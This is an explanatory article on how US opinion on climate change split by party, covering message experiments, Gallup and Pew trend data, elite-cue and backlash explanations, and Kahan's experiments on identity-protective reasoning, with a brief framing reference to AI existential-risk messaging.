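# Climate risk communication, political polarization and the lessons for AI risk messaging

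## What polarization is and how studies of messages measure it

Climate risk communication is both the practice of telling the public about the dangers of a warming climate and the study of which messages work. Over about three decades, its researchers have told people that nearly all climate scientists agree, warned them of catastrophe, and rewritten the same facts for different audiences. In the same period, American opinion on climate split by party. People who warn of AI existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control from humans, now face a similar task and disagree about what to learn from climate communication. Both groups want to know whether messages about a large, uncertain risk can raise support for action without dividing the public by party.

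Early science communicators mostly worked from the information deficit model, which assumes that people reject scientific findings because they lack knowledge and that more information will persuade them. *Mapping mental models of science communication* dates this approach to the 1960s and ties it to science education. According to Encyclopedia.pub, social scientists coined the term in the 1980s to describe a widespread belief, without endorsing it. Applied to climate, the model implies that doubt will shrink if scientists explain the greenhouse effect clearly and often enough. It also implies that if ignorance causes the political parties to disagree, their best-informed members should disagree least, a prediction that the legal scholar Dan Kahan later tested.

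### Polarization and sorting

Polarization is growing distance between groups in what they believe or want. In American research, the groups are usually supporters of rival parties. Partisan sorting occurs when a belief becomes more closely aligned with party. This can happen because people change the belief or because they change party, and the difference is easy to miss.

The gap between two parties in concern about climate change can widen because people switch parties or because they change their minds. Suppose each party has 50 members, 30 of whom are concerned. If ten concerned members of party B move to party A and ten unconcerned members of A move to B, concern rises to 80% in A and falls to 40% in B, though nobody has changed their mind. The percentages would be the same if nobody switched parties, but ten unconcerned members of A became concerned and ten concerned members of B stopped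 being concerned.

| | Concerned in party A | Concerned in party B | Concerned overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 60 of 100 |
| After 20 people switch parties | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 |
| After 20 people change their minds | 40 of 50 (80%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 60 of 100 |

Political scientists disagree about whether party switching counts as polarization. Abrams and Fiorina (2015), in *Party Sorting*, speak of polarization when the extremes grow at the expense of the middle, whereas party switching leaves the overall distribution of views in the public unchanged. An essay from the Hoover Institution applies the same distinction to the United States, where it argues that the middle still exists but neither party welcomes it. A reply to Fiorina, The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013), treats sorting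 and polarization as "two sides of the same phenomenon" and points out that the tie between party and policy positions has tightened for most Americans, not just activists. Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes (2012), in *Affect, Not Ideology*, argue for a definition of polarization that does not rest on policy preferences. Mason (2015) notes that partisan bias, activism and anger rose as Americans sorted, while their positions on issues moved comparatively little.

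For someone who writes climate messages, how the gap arose matters more than what it is called. If it opened because people switched parties, messages didn't cause it, and better wording is unlikely to close it. The gap has political consequences either way, because only 40% of the members a party B politician answers to are now concerned about climate change, down from 60%.

Elite cues, in which a politician or other prominent figure shows followers which position belongs to their side, can change minds along party lines. Researchers can imitate these cues in a survey. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied the source and wording of messages about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. A source from their own party raised the share of Democrats who wanted both geoengineering and emissions cuts from 62% to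 65%. Republicans' policy preferences hardly moved. The effect is modest, but it comes from a brief exposure in a survey, while real cues are repeated for years.

### What polls and experiments can show

A poll that puts the same question to a new sample every year can show that concern fell in party B, but not why. The cause could be a recession, a speech by the party's leader, an advertising campaign, or concerned members leaving for party A. A panel survey, which interviews the same people each time, can distinguish people who switched parties from people who changed their minds, but it does not show what changed their minds.

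Without a comparison group, a trend can even suggest the opposite of a program's real effect. *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for education researchers, uses the example of an invented program meant to reduce aggression among pupils. In one scenario, aggression scores rise over the year from 17.7 to 23.8 at schools with the program, which looks like failure, but they rise from 17.6 to 27.4 at similar schools without it. The program made the increase smaller than it would otherwise have been. A climate campaign that runs while concern is falling could likewise look useless or harmful even if it slowed the decline.

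A survey experiment measures a message's effect by comparing people who read it with people who did not. Researchers randomly assign participants to read the message or to join a control group that reads something irrelevant or nothing, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, politics and prior opinion, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the message. Researchers can also check whether the groups are similar. In *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, an experiment on a warning about the state of the climate, the groups were similar in environmental concern, conservatism and gender.

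Many researchers also preregister their studies, which means that before they collect or analyze the data, they record what they expect, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. This makes it harder to measure many outcomes and report only the one that changed. The plan for a *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* is one such preregistration. A megastudy tests many treatments against each other in one large sample with a common outcome. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes this format, which avoids having to compare, for example, a Dutch student sample from one year with an American online panel from another.

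*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest climate example, a tournament with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers assigned each person to one of eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

The average effect of a message does not show whether it divides people. Suppose a message raises concern by five points in party A and lowers it by five in party B. If the parties are equal in size, the average effect is zero, but the gap between them has grown by ten points. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect in each party and then compare the two. In *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis*, one version of a warning was meant to strengthen readers' sense that they could act. It improved intentions among Democrats but produced no statistically significant change among Republicans.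 That pattern alone does not prove that the parties responded differently, because random variation could have hidden a similar-sized effect among Republicans.

*The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues, 2024) used the tournament data to compare the two groups directly, splitting participants in each country into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The halves did not differ significantly in how any of the eleven interventions affected their belief in climate change. Their policy support differed significantly in response to only one intervention, a set of gloomy facts, which lowered support more among conservatives than among liberals.

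This is fairly good news for communicators, but the tournament measured only immediate reactions. Participants, most of them recruited through online platforms, answered within minutes of the intervention, and no politician had told them what people like them should think of it. An experiment like this can show that a message does not split readers who see it alone on a screen. It does not show whether the message would split them after a month of partisan argument. Polls are often the only record of that, although it is hard to infer causes from them.

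### How large is an effect?

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average of the treated group − average of the control group) / pooled standard deviation

"Pooled" means that the calculation uses the spread of both groups, each weighted by its size. Statisticians by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but percentiles are more informative. If answers follow a bell curve, a message with *d* = 0.1 moves the average treated person from the 50th percentile of the control group to about the 54th, and one with *d* = 0.5 moves them to about the 69th. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, those effects are 2.5 and 12.5 points.

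Such a spread is realistic. On the tournament's 0 to 100 scale of climate belief, Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues report standard deviations of 22.6 in the liberal half of the control group and 26.1 in the conservative half. Behavioral scientists had proposed and rated the eleven interventions, and the one that raised belief most gained 2.3 points, a *d* of roughly 0.09. That is about a third of the 6.5-point gap between the liberal and conservative halves of the control group (80.7 against 74.2), and it was measured within a single session. Belief was already high in this sample, which left many participants little room to move up.

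The same message can produce a different *d* in a different sample. Climate skeptics' answers, for instance, may vary less than the general public's. If the standard deviation is 12.5 among skeptics and 25 among the public, a gain of 2.5 points in both groups is a *d* of 0.2 for skeptics and 0.1 for the public. Changes in percentages can also be described in two ways. The rise from 62% to 65% among Democrats in the geoengineering experiment is an increase of three percentage points, or about 5%.

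### From belief to behavior

A message can work by changing belief (climate change is happening and humans cause it), worry (it troubles me), policy support (I favor a carbon tax) or behavior (I gave money, I went to the meeting). Studies do not always measure these separately. The belief scale in the tournament combined a statement that human activities cause climate change with others that call it a serious threat and a global emergency, but a person could accept that humans cause climate change and still doubt that it is an emergency.

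Different interventions in the tournament worked best for belief, policy support and sharing. Making climate change feel close, with examples of recent disasters in the participant's own country, raised belief the most. Writing a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. The gloomy facts raised willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%. To measure behavior, Vlasceanu and colleagues offered a tedious number-screening task and paid for a real tree for every page a participant completed. None of the eleven interventions increased tree planting, and four appeared to reduce it, including the three that worked best on the other outcomes.

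The study's design may explain part of that reversal. The interventions that lowered planting also took the longest, and people who have just written a letter may have little patience left for screening numbers. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time in an exploratory analysis, five interventions showed a positive effect on planting, though some of the negative effects remained.

Other experiments also weaken the picture of a ladder. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers gave newspaper articles to 935 climate skeptics. Belief in the urgency of the problem rose by 0.23 standard deviations, but a combined index of belief, policy support, action and donations rose by only 0.072, and the change in belief accounted for most of that. In *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*, one of three messages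 about what other people think and do told participants that more and more people were becoming concerned. It raised policy support without a significant rise in belief.

This has ordinary explanations. Agreeing with a statement takes no effort. Supporting a carbon tax also depends on opinions about prices and government, which facts about the atmosphere can't settle. Behavior takes time or money, and people do the same thing for different reasons. In the tournament's control group, Berkebile-Weinberg and colleagues found a left-right gap in belief (*d* = 0.35) and in policy support (0.27), yet conservatives planted about as many trees as liberals. The data were about 23 times as likely if there was no difference in planting as if there was one. Beliefs also predicted behavior less well among more conservative participants. Perhaps some of them planted trees because they like trees. Planting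 trees is also a private act, so the result may not carry over to voting or joining a campaign.

Messages can change political behavior, at least among people willing to log it. In *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment*, researchers sent participants moral arguments for climate action through an app and had them record what they did, from looking up information to joining a campaign group. The rate of such actions was 34% higher in the treated group than in the control group. The difference looks smaller when measured in days, since treated participants recorded at least one action on about 18 of the 56 days and the control group on about 16.

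## How climate belief split by party in the United States

Global warming was not a partisan issue when it gained national attention in the hot summer of 1988. George H. W. Bush, who was running for president, criticized people who felt powerless to do anything about the greenhouse effect, as Limburg recalls in *Climate Change Is Politically Polarizing*. In a 1990 Gallup poll, Democrats, independents and Republicans gave nearly identical answers when asked how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming (Guber 2013, *A Cooling Climate for Change*).

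Gallup has also asked for almost three decades whether the effects of global warming have already begun, so a single question is enough to follow the party gap. The figures below come from Guber for 1998, McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011) for 2001 to 2010, and Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* for 2026. The gaps use unrounded percentages where these exist.

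| Year | Democrats who say the effects have begun | Republicans who say so | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

A little of the growth in the partisan gap after 2010 may come from differences in how partisans are counted. In their tests of polarization, McCright and Dunlap grouped independents who lean toward a party with that party, while Gallup's 2026 report lists independents separately. Leaners tend to hold milder views, so leaving them out makes the parties look further apart.

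On this question, Democrats moved further than Republicans between 1998 and 2026, gaining 36 points while Republicans lost 19. On the cause of warming, Republicans moved further. Between 2001 and 2026, the share telling Gallup that human pollution was mainly responsible rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans. Most writers on the split focus on why Republicans turned against climate science, but any explanation of the gap has to cover the changes in both parties.

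McCright and Dunlap tested whether other differences between the parties' supporters could explain the growing gap. They combined ten annual Gallup polls of about 1,000 adults each and looked at four questions: whether warming has begun, whether humans cause it, whether it worries people a great deal and whether it will seriously threaten their way of life. They controlled for age, race, income, religious attendance and sympathy with the environmental movement, among other things. Party and ideology still predicted people's answers to all four questions more strongly as the decade went on. The gap between liberals and conservatives on whether warming has begun grew from 18 points to 44.

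Guber covered a longer period with fewer polls, from 1990, 2000 and 2010. She scored each person's total worry about the six environmental problems from 0 to 18, then compared the predicted scores of a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican who were otherwise average. The predicted difference was 1.0 points in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010. By 2010, the parties were further apart on global warming than on any other national problem in Gallup's survey, though the gap on illegal immigration was nearly as large.

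Republicans and Democrats had also diverged, though less sharply, on air pollution, toxic waste and the loss of rainforests. This is a problem for any explanation that applies only to climate. A campaign against climate scientists, for example, would not obviously make Republicans less worried about toxic waste.

### The campaign to spread doubt

McCright and Dunlap trace the politics of the split to an organized effort that began in the early 1990s. After the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio raised the prospect of global environmental regulation, conservative foundations and think tanks, with support from oil and coal companies, attacked the science behind it and promoted a small number of contrarian scientists. Republican leaders took up the contrarians' claims and challenged mainstream researchers after their party won control of Congress in 1994. Reporters who felt obliged to present both sides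 gave the contrarians more attention than their evidence deserved. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway tell a similar story in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), and it is probably still the most familiar explanation of the divide.

Both sides of this debate agree that the campaign existed, but they disagree about whether its message reached voters. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, attribute the partisan split to cues from politicians instead. Their Breakthrough Institute essay, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, argues against the older account using their counts of American news stories from the 1980s to 2014. People or groups who denied climate science appeared in at most 25% of stories. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16% of their messages denied the science, and most of those came around the time of the Kyoto Protocol,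 the 1997 treaty on emissions. Stories that stressed scientific uncertainty fell from almost 45% of coverage in 1997 to about 10% in 2014.

Doubt in the news was most common when Democrats and Republicans gave Gallup the same answer, and it became less common as their answers diverged. This timing fits poorly with the idea that doubt in the news divided the public.

These counts don't rule out that the campaign mattered. A quarter of stories is not a trivial share, and Merkley and Stecula found that Fox News was far more likely than other outlets to carry messages disputing the consensus. Counting newspaper and television stories would also miss talk radio, which McCright and Dunlap list among conservatives' main sources of news. More importantly, Merkley and Stecula accept that the campaign could have had an important influence on Republican officeholders. If so, the think tanks' work would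 have reached voters later, through politicians they trusted, and counting contrarian scientists in the news would not detect it.

### Climate and evolution

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) tested whether political leaders shaped conservatives' doubts about climate change by comparing them with doubts about evolution. Scientists agree on both subjects and many conservatives doubt them on both, but politicians argue far more about climate. If conservatives' doubts came simply from distrust of scientists, following the news should affect both doubts about equally.

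Political news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' skepticism about climate change, but it was unrelated to their views on evolution. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe what scientists said about it. That makes it hard to argue that fixed features of conservative psychology or values alone produced the later skepticism.

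Tesler also ran a national survey experiment. The results suggest that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it, but that a growing congressional consensus on evolution would not change doubts about evolution.

Still, people choose how much news to follow, and those who follow it closely differ from those who don't in ways a survey may miss. Tesler's comparison with evolution removes some of those differences but not all. Attentive conservatives also hear from senators, radio hosts, think tank scholars and Democrats. The comparison shows that something in political discourse matters for beliefs about climate change and not for beliefs about evolution, but it doesn't separate the effects of these speakers.

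### Followers of one party, opponents of the other

Republican voters could have become skeptical of climate change by following Republican leaders or by reacting against Democratic ones. Merkley and Stecula put more weight on the reaction against Democrats. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to build a quarterly measure of climate skepticism from 2001 to 2014, with a rougher annual measure going back to 1986. They also used automated text analysis to track how often the news carried messages from each party's politicians.

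By their count, Democrats supplied most of the cues. At various points they appeared in more than half of news stories about climate change, and since the 1990s between 90% and 100% of their messages had endorsed climate science or climate policy. Republicans appeared less and less after 2001, eventually in under 10% of stories, and their messages were ambiguous for years. During George W. Bush's presidency, under 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. Their messages became more negative under Barack Obama, and in his second term over 40% opposed climate science or climate policy.

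Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages in the news increased, which is consistent with a backlash. But other factors were rising at the same time, including Obama's prominence and conservative hostility to government regulation in general, and a time series from one country cannot separate their effects from those of the messages. To get better evidence of cause, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more skeptical views. People on Mechanical Turk are not a representative sample, and the experiment measured one reaction to one message.

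Jack Zhou of Duke University described a similar reaction in a 2016 guest commentary for RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. Republicans who saw messages favoring climate action were more opposed to government action than a control group and more certain of their opinions. The effects were two to three times as large among those highly interested in politics, roughly a third of the Republicans in his sample. But researchers usually don't find backlash when the message isn't tied to a party. In the 63-country tournament, for instance, liberals and conservatives changed their beliefs about equally.

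Other experiments suggest that Republican leaders can influence opinion on climate change. Benegal and Scruggs, in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested corrections of false climate claims from different partisan sources and found that Republicans who spoke against their party's interest persuaded people best. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, tested appeals on 1,850 people and found that attributing them to Republican or military leaders could make them more effective. These results fit the view that Republican voters listen to Republicans, but they concern what would happen if Republican leaders spoke up for climate science and can't establish how much damage those leaders did by attacking it or staying silent.

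Outside experiments, voters rarely hear from only one party. In February 2015 Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, brought a snowball onto the Senate floor to mock the idea of warming. A Democratic colleague replied by listing scientific societies and told listeners they could believe those societies or "the Senator with the snowball" (quoted in *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*, 2021). A Republican who saw this exchange on the news got a cue from each party within a few seconds. If he became more skeptical, it would be impossible to tell which cue caused it.

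Backlash explains only the Republican side of the gap. Democrats' 36-point rise on Gallup's question since 1998 looks more like voters following their party's leaders, and perhaps also responding to the scientific evidence, which grew stronger over the period.

### Did Al Gore polarize climate change?

Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006. Guber, like Merkley and Stecula, treats him as a leading example of a messenger who alienated the other party. Merkley and Stecula report that he appeared in nearly a quarter of network broadcasts about climate change in 2007 and in almost one in five newspaper stories. Guber finds it "tempting to suggest" that activists such as Gore emboldened their opponents and politicized the issue by accident.

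The yearly Gallup polls in McCright and Dunlap's article, taken each March, allow a rough test of the film's effect. The gap had already grown from 11 points to 25 by March 2006, two months before the film opened. In March 2007, after the film had won an Academy Award, the gap was 24 points, and Republican belief had risen slightly, from 45% to 46%. Republican belief then fell to 42% in 2008 and 32% in 2009. Each party's figure rests on roughly 400 people a year, with a margin of error of about five points, so the small changes mean little. The 2009 drop is larger than chance would normally produce, but it came nearly three years after the film, a few weeks into Obama's presidency and during a severe recession. Belief among Democrats also fell that year, from 76% to 68%, which suggests that the economy contributed.

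So the film did not start the split, and it had no visible effect on Republicans in its first year. An effect of Gore himself is harder to rule out, because Republicans had years to connect him with climate change before he made the film. He was vice president when the Clinton administration negotiated the Kyoto treaty. As the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, he called for urgent action on climate change, while Bush questioned the science.

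Conservative media also helped link climate change to Gore. More than half of Fox News's climate change stories in 2007 featured him. Merkley and Stecula correctly count this as exposure to a Democratic cue, but Fox's editors chose to feature Gore, and viewers saw him as Fox presented him. The backlash against Gore and the influence of conservative media therefore overlap.

### Changed minds or changed parties

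The part of the gap that comes from people switching parties needs none of these explanations. Gallup draws a new sample each year, so neither Guber nor McCright and Dunlap could tell whether a skeptical Republican in 2010 had been, in 2001, a Republican who accepted climate science or a skeptical Democrat. McCright and Dunlap cite work by the sociologist Delia Baldassarri and the statistician Andrew Gelman, who found that on political issues generally, Americans had changed parties to match their opinions more than they had made their opinions consistent with one another.

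Switching parties would not change the share of Americans who said warming had begun. That share rose from 54% in 2001 to 61% in 2008, then fell to 50% in 2010, so many people must have changed their answers in those two years. Belief fell more among Republicans than among Democrats. In 2026 the national share was again 61%, only seven points above 2001, but the party gap had grown by more than 40 points. That pattern could result from large numbers of people switching parties, or from Democrats and Republicans changing their minds in opposite directions.

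Party switching alone seems unlikely to explain the widening gap, at least in the first decade. If the two parties are equal in size, widening the gap from 11 points to 41 between 2001 and 2010 would require about 15% of each party's members to switch sides, all of them to the party that matched their view of the climate. Yet climate and the environment have rarely influenced how people vote, as Guber notes. People did switch parties over other issues, and those who left the Republicans over abortion or the Iraq war, for example, probably worried more about the climate than those who stayed. But if switching was only loosely linked to climate views, even more people would have had to switch. A party's average can also shift without anyone changing their mind, as young voters join and older ones die, and over 28 years this could add up.

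The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is further evidence that party switching does not fully explain the split, since people can change parties without changing their ideology. But some people may also have changed whether they call themselves liberal or conservative. Only a survey that follows the same people over many years could measure how much each process contributed.

### Leaders moved first

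Politicians divided by party before voters did. Guber notes that votes in Congress on environmental issues had split along party lines since at least the 1970s, when researchers found that party did little to predict the public's environmental concern. Republican leaders in Congress attacked climate science from the mid-1990s, but Gallup's question showed no party gap among voters as late as 1998.

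Guber recounts that the psychologist Jon Krosnick and his colleagues observed this process early, by interviewing Americans before and after the debate over the Kyoto treaty in late 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but partisans began to move toward the leaders they trusted. Judging by the 1998 figures, this shift was apparently small or short-lived, and the issue went quiet for several years after Kyoto. The lasting split appeared in the 2000s, after the argument between leaders had resumed and intensified.

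This order favors the elite-cue explanation over the idea that politicians merely followed their voters. But it does not prove that leaders changed voters' beliefs, and leaders have their own reasons to change position. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that lawmakers' attention to climate change responded to news stories and outside events. Once voters had taken sides, they also began to constrain their leaders. McCright and Dunlap write that by the 2010 election, skepticism about climate change had become a litmus test for Republican candidates. By then, Republicans who wanted to speak up for climate science had to win primaries among voters who had learned from the party to reject it.

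### Why attentive partisans moved most

A party cue influences only people who notice it. People who ignore politics may not know where the parties stand on climate change, while those who follow it daily hear their party's position repeatedly, usually from sources on one side. McCright and Dunlap's figures on belief that warming has begun, averaged over 2001 to 2010, fit this account.

| | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
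| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No college degree | 59% | 40% | 19 |
| College degree | 79% | 45% | 34 |
| Say they understand the issue less than very well | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Say they understand it very well | 79% | 37% | 42 |

Guber found the same pattern for worry in 2010. Democrats who thought they understood global warming were more worried than other Democrats, while Republicans who thought they understood it were less worried than other Republicans. This is a serious problem for the information deficit model, under which better-informed partisans should agree more.

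However, people rated their own understanding in these polls, which can differ from what they actually know. A Republican who is sure that warming is a hoax may well say he understands it very well because he already holds that opinion. A college degree is a measure less open to this problem, and Republicans with degrees were slightly more likely than those without to say that warming had begun. The difference was much larger among Democrats.

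In the Kyoto interviews, by contrast, the people who knew least about global warming followed their leaders most. Perhaps leaders' cues most influence people without an opinion while an issue is new. Later, when everyone has heard the arguments, attentive partisans may be the people who still receive cues and care about matching them. Kahan designed his experiments to test that last possibility, that people reason to protect their place in a group.

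### The gap since 2020

The partisan gap has stayed very wide in the 2020s, but it has not grown on every measure. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change, a gap of 56 points. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the decade that Pew has asked about this, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026). It persisted after Democrats passed a climate law without Republican votes in 2022 and after the Trump administration reversed many climate policies.

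The exact size of the partisan gap depends on how the question is worded. According to PureSource News, Pew's 2026 figures show that 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans say warming is mostly due to human activity, compared with 90% and 28% in Gallup's poll. Pew's results include people who are unsure or who see no solid evidence of warming, whereas nearly everyone in Gallup's poll chose between human and natural causes. Comparing Pew's figure for one year with Gallup's for another could therefore suggest a false trend or hide a real one.

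Republicans and Democrats have continued to move apart in how much they worry about climate change. The share of Republicans who worry a great deal averaged 15% between 2009 and 2016 and 11% since then, with a record low of 6% in 2026. Among Democrats, the average rose from 49% to 69%. Many Republicans still worry about other environmental problems. UPI (2026) reported from the same Gallup survey that 38% of them worry a great deal about polluted drinking water. In fall 2025, 65% of liberal Democrats called global warming very important to their vote, up 12 points since 2014, compared with 4% of conservative Republicans, down 4 points. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global warming a vital issue in voting decisions* reproduces these voting figures from Yale and George Mason universities.

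Republican views of climate news have recently moved the other way. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that the news exaggerates the seriousness of global warming fell from 78% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, while the share who said the news underestimates it rose from 6% to 14%. Gallup suggests that the administration's retreat from climate policy may explain why more Americans overall now think the news underestimates the problem. This is one year's change in a small group, and it came in the same poll as the record low in Republican worry.

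Only 15% of liberal and moderate Republicans call global warming very important to their vote, but that is nearly four times the share of conservative Republicans who do. Republicans may also differ by age, though Gallup's 2026 report does not break down their responses that way. If younger Republicans do worry more, the party's average will rise as they replace older members only if they stay worried as they age.

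## Kahan's experiments on knowledge, identity and climate risk

Gallup's evidence that better-informed partisans disagree more relies on college degrees and on people's own ratings of how well they understand the issue. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School instead tested people on science and arithmetic. He explains the results by identity-protective reasoning, in which people assess evidence in ways that let them keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group.

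### Two scales of values

Kahan's explanation is part of cultural cognition, a broader theory that people judge risks in ways that fit the values of the groups they belong to. The theory builds on *Risk and Culture* (1982), in which Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky linked fears about technology and the environment to ideas about how society should be organized.

Researchers measure these values on two scales. The hierarchy-egalitarianism scale concerns whether authority should follow social rank, including distinctions of class, race and gender. The individualism-communitarianism scale concerns whether people should look after themselves without interference or society should secure everyone's welfare, even if that limits individual choice. The short version of each scale has six statements, which people rate on a six-point scale from disagreement to agreement. Agreeing that the country has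 gone too far in pushing equal rights raises a person's hierarchy score, and agreeing that the government interferes far too much in everyday life raises the individualism score.

The theory predicts that people who are both hierarchical and individualist will doubt that climate change is dangerous, because accepting the danger would justify restrictions on commerce and industry, which they value. Egalitarian communitarians already blame commerce and industry for inequality, so they should readily believe that both are also dangerous. The theory also covers the other two combinations of values, predicting, for example, that hierarchical communitarians will see abortion as a risky procedure and egalitarian individualists will not.

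Some of the statements are close to ordinary political opinions, so it is less surprising that they predict views on climate change. But they measure more than party. In the survey reported in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012), the average hierarchical individualist was an independent who leaned Republican and was slightly conservative. The two value scales accounted for 31% of the variation in how dangerous people thought climate change was, party and ideology for 24%, and all four measures together for 35%. The scales could still be a finer measure of politics rather than a measure of culture.

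### More knowledge, wider gap

In the January 2010 survey, 1,540 American adults rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also answered eight general science questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, and 14 numeracy problems, which test how well people understand and use numbers. On one numeracy problem, only 12% correctly answered that a ball costs five cents if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball.

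Under the information deficit model, concern should rise with science literacy and numeracy. It instead fell very slightly, with a correlation of −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy. Values mattered far more. Egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 on average and hierarchical individualists at 3.15.

Kahan and his colleagues then found that the two groups' levels of concern were further apart at higher scores. The published regression coefficients imply that concern among hierarchical individualists drops from about 3.5 for people one standard deviation below the average score to 2.7 for people one standard deviation above it. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern rises from about 8.2 to 8.4 over the same range. The gap widens by roughly one point, from almost five.

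This widening is small for such a well-known result. Letting the effect of values vary with test scores raised the share of variation explained from 30% to 31%. It is more certain that the gap did not shrink as scores rose, which is enough to contradict the idea that scientific ignorance causes it.

The tests also covered general science rather than climate science, so the survey doesn't show what happens when people learn how greenhouse gases trap heat. People who do well on such tests also differ from others in many ways. For instance, they may follow politics more closely and so hear more party cues.

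Kahan and colleagues offered a different explanation, which they called provisional. One person's opinion of climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but it can lose that person friends. They imagined a worker at an Oklahoma City oil refinery who admits to worrying about warming, and an English professor in Boston who tells colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. Each would be better off agreeing with the people around them. Someone who is good with numbers has the same incentive and is better at finding reasons to agree. If everyone reasons this way, the public fails to recognize a danger that threatens them all.

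### Judging an expert by his conclusion

In *Cultural cognition of scientific consensus* (2011), Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested how people decide who counts as an expert. They showed participants profiles of fictional scientists with strong academic credentials and varied the scientists' conclusions. Egalitarian communitarians were more willing to call a scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on climate change if he said it was a serious danger, while hierarchical individualists were more willing if he said the evidence was inconclusive.

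If people choose their experts this way, each group can honestly believe that most experts agree with it. This is one reason Kahan later criticized campaigns that tell the public how many climate scientists agree.

It is sometimes reasonable to judge an expert by his conclusion, though. If a doctor with excellent credentials told you that smoking was harmless, you would probably doubt the doctor. People who are already confident about climate change, in either direction, may judge scientists the same way.

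### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan's best-known experiment presented people with a table of numbers instead of a scientist. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four versions of the same problem. In two versions, researchers had tested a new skin cream, and the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without it. The numbers below are invented but have the same structure as the study's.

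| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used the cream | 200 | 70 | 74% |
| Did not use it | 100 | 20 | 83% |

Participants saw only the counts and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than those who didn't. In the first version, the correct answer was worse, because a smaller share of the people who used the cream got better. Someone in a hurry might wrongly conclude that the cream works after noticing only that 200 is more than 70, or that 200 is more than 100. The second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream did help.

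The other two versions used the same numbers as the skin cream problem, but the rows were cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime fell or rose. In one version the correct answer was that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, which suits liberals, and in the other that it was more likely to rise in those cities, which suits conservatives.

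Overall, 59% of participants got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate participants did better and politics made no difference. Three quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, compared with 48% of the more numerate half as a whole. In the handgun ban version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth were right.

The researchers then used a statistical model to compare partisans whose side the correct answer supported with those whose side it contradicted. The first group was more likely to answer correctly, by 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy and 45 points among people with high numeracy.

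| Correct answer about cities with a ban | Political side | Gain in accuracy from low to high numeracy, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crime more likely to fall | Liberal Democrats | 32 (±20) |
| Crime more likely to rise | Conservative Republicans | 21 (±16) |
| Crime more likely to rise | Liberal Democrats | 11 (±20) |
| Crime more likely to fall | Conservative Republicans | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy clearly helped participants only when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people did the harder calculation only when the shortcut gave an answer they didn't like.

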